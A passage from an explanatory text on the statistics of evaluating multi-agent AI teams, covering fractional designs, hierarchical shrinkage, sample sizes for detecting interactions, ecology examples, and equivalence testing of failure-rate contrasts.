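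With five roles, testing half of the 32 teams is enough to estimate every main effect and pairwise interaction separately, but each pairwise interaction is then confounded with the three-way interaction among the other three roles. Designers accept this because they expect three-way interactions to be small. That expectation is risky when the concern is one disastrous combination. In the example where only the team with five cheaper models departs from the additive prediction, an evaluator could run the 16 teams with an even number of cheaper models. The data would fit the additive model perfectly because that half excludes the team with five. If the evaluator ran the other half, that team's excess would be spread across the estimates of every main effect and every pairwise interaction.

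A fractional design for safety work should include the teams the operator is most likely to deploy, even if they aren't in the chosen fraction.

### Hierarchical models

Testing each pair separately ignores what the other pairs reveal about the usual size of an interaction. A hierarchical model assumes that the true contrasts come from a common distribution and estimates its spread, τ, from the data. If the average contrast is zero, the model multiplies each estimate by

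τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

Suppose the 45 estimated contrasts have a standard deviation of 3.6 points and each has a standard error of 3 points. Their variance is about 13, of which chance accounts for 9. That leaves 4, so τ is about 2 points. The multiplier is 4/13, so an estimate of 8 points shrinks to 2.5, with an uncertainty of about 1.7. If more runs reduced the standard error to 1 point, the same estimate would shrink only to 6.4.

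Shrinkage counteracts the exaggeration that comes from picking out the largest estimates. Gelman notes that the factor of 16 doesn't generally apply to such Bayesian estimates, because they use information from outside the single comparison. But shrinkage also reduces estimates that are large for a real reason. If 44 pairs barely interact and one is dangerous, a model that assumes interactions follow a bell curve will understate the dangerous one. A distribution with heavier tails shrinks extreme estimates less. The choice of scale still matters, because a hierarchical logistic regression shrinks interactions towards additivity in log-odds, not in failure rates.

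### When a study finds no interaction

Small studies have made interactions hard to detect in ecology, where researchers test whether pairs of stressors, such as warming and pesticides, do more or less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. *Classifying ecosystem stressor interactions* (Burgess, Purves and colleagues, 2021) analysed 545 such pairs in fresh water and found that most individual results were consistent with additivity. The paper also simulated food chains in which the true interactions were known. Plausible measurement errors hid most of these interactions, so the additive results could be an effect of noisy data. Pooling the studies didn't solve the problem, because in the simulations the pooled result could suggest that stressors weaken each other overall even when pairs that reinforced each other were just as common as pairs that weakened each other.

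Burgess, Jackson and Murrell (2022) later calculated how many replicates such experiments need in *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions*. Fewer than 1% of the freshwater experiments had more than eight replicates per treatment. If the interaction contrast is as large as the standard deviation of a single measurement, reaching 80% power takes about 34 replicates, and if it is half as large, more than 100. The planner and coder's contrast is 0.22 standard deviations, which is why it takes 650. In the paper's simulations, the significant results from very small samples overstated the true interaction about threefold.

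Failing to reject an additive null model is therefore not evidence that effects add. To support that claim, the evaluator needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the contrast is at least as large in magnitude as a bound chosen in advance. In the usual version, the test rejects this hypothesis at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the contrast lies entirely between the negative and positive bounds.

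The two kinds of test can disagree in both directions. Suppose the bound is 3 points:

| Failure rates | Runs per cell | Contrast | 95% interval | Significant interaction? | Equivalent to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 6%, 8%, 14% | 100 | 2.0 points | −8 to 12 | No | No |
| 2%, 6%, 8%, 13.2% | 10,000 | 1.2 points | 0.2 to 2.2 | Yes | Yes |

The first study found no interaction but can't rule out a large one. The second found a real interaction that is too small to matter by the evaluator's standard.

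Showing that an interaction is close to zero usually takes more runs than detecting one. If the planner's and coder's effects added exactly, an evaluator would need about 2,430 runs per cell for an 80% chance of showing that the contrast is within 3 points of zero. An operator who worries only about extra failures can test the upper bound alone, which takes about 1,750 runs per cell. Wang used this kind of one-sided test to check that showing agents fewer tools at a time didn't make them miss the right one. The test allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points, and the new interface passed because the 95% interval ran from no change to a gain of about 4 points.

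To claim that two downgrades are harmless alone but harmful together, an evaluator needs an equivalence test for each downgrade and a test for harm from the pair. The equivalence tests take most of the runs. Showing that one downgrade alone adds less than 1 point to the failure rate takes about 2,400 runs of the standard team and 2,400 of the team with that downgrade. Testing the other downgrade takes another 2,400, since the standard team's runs can be reused.
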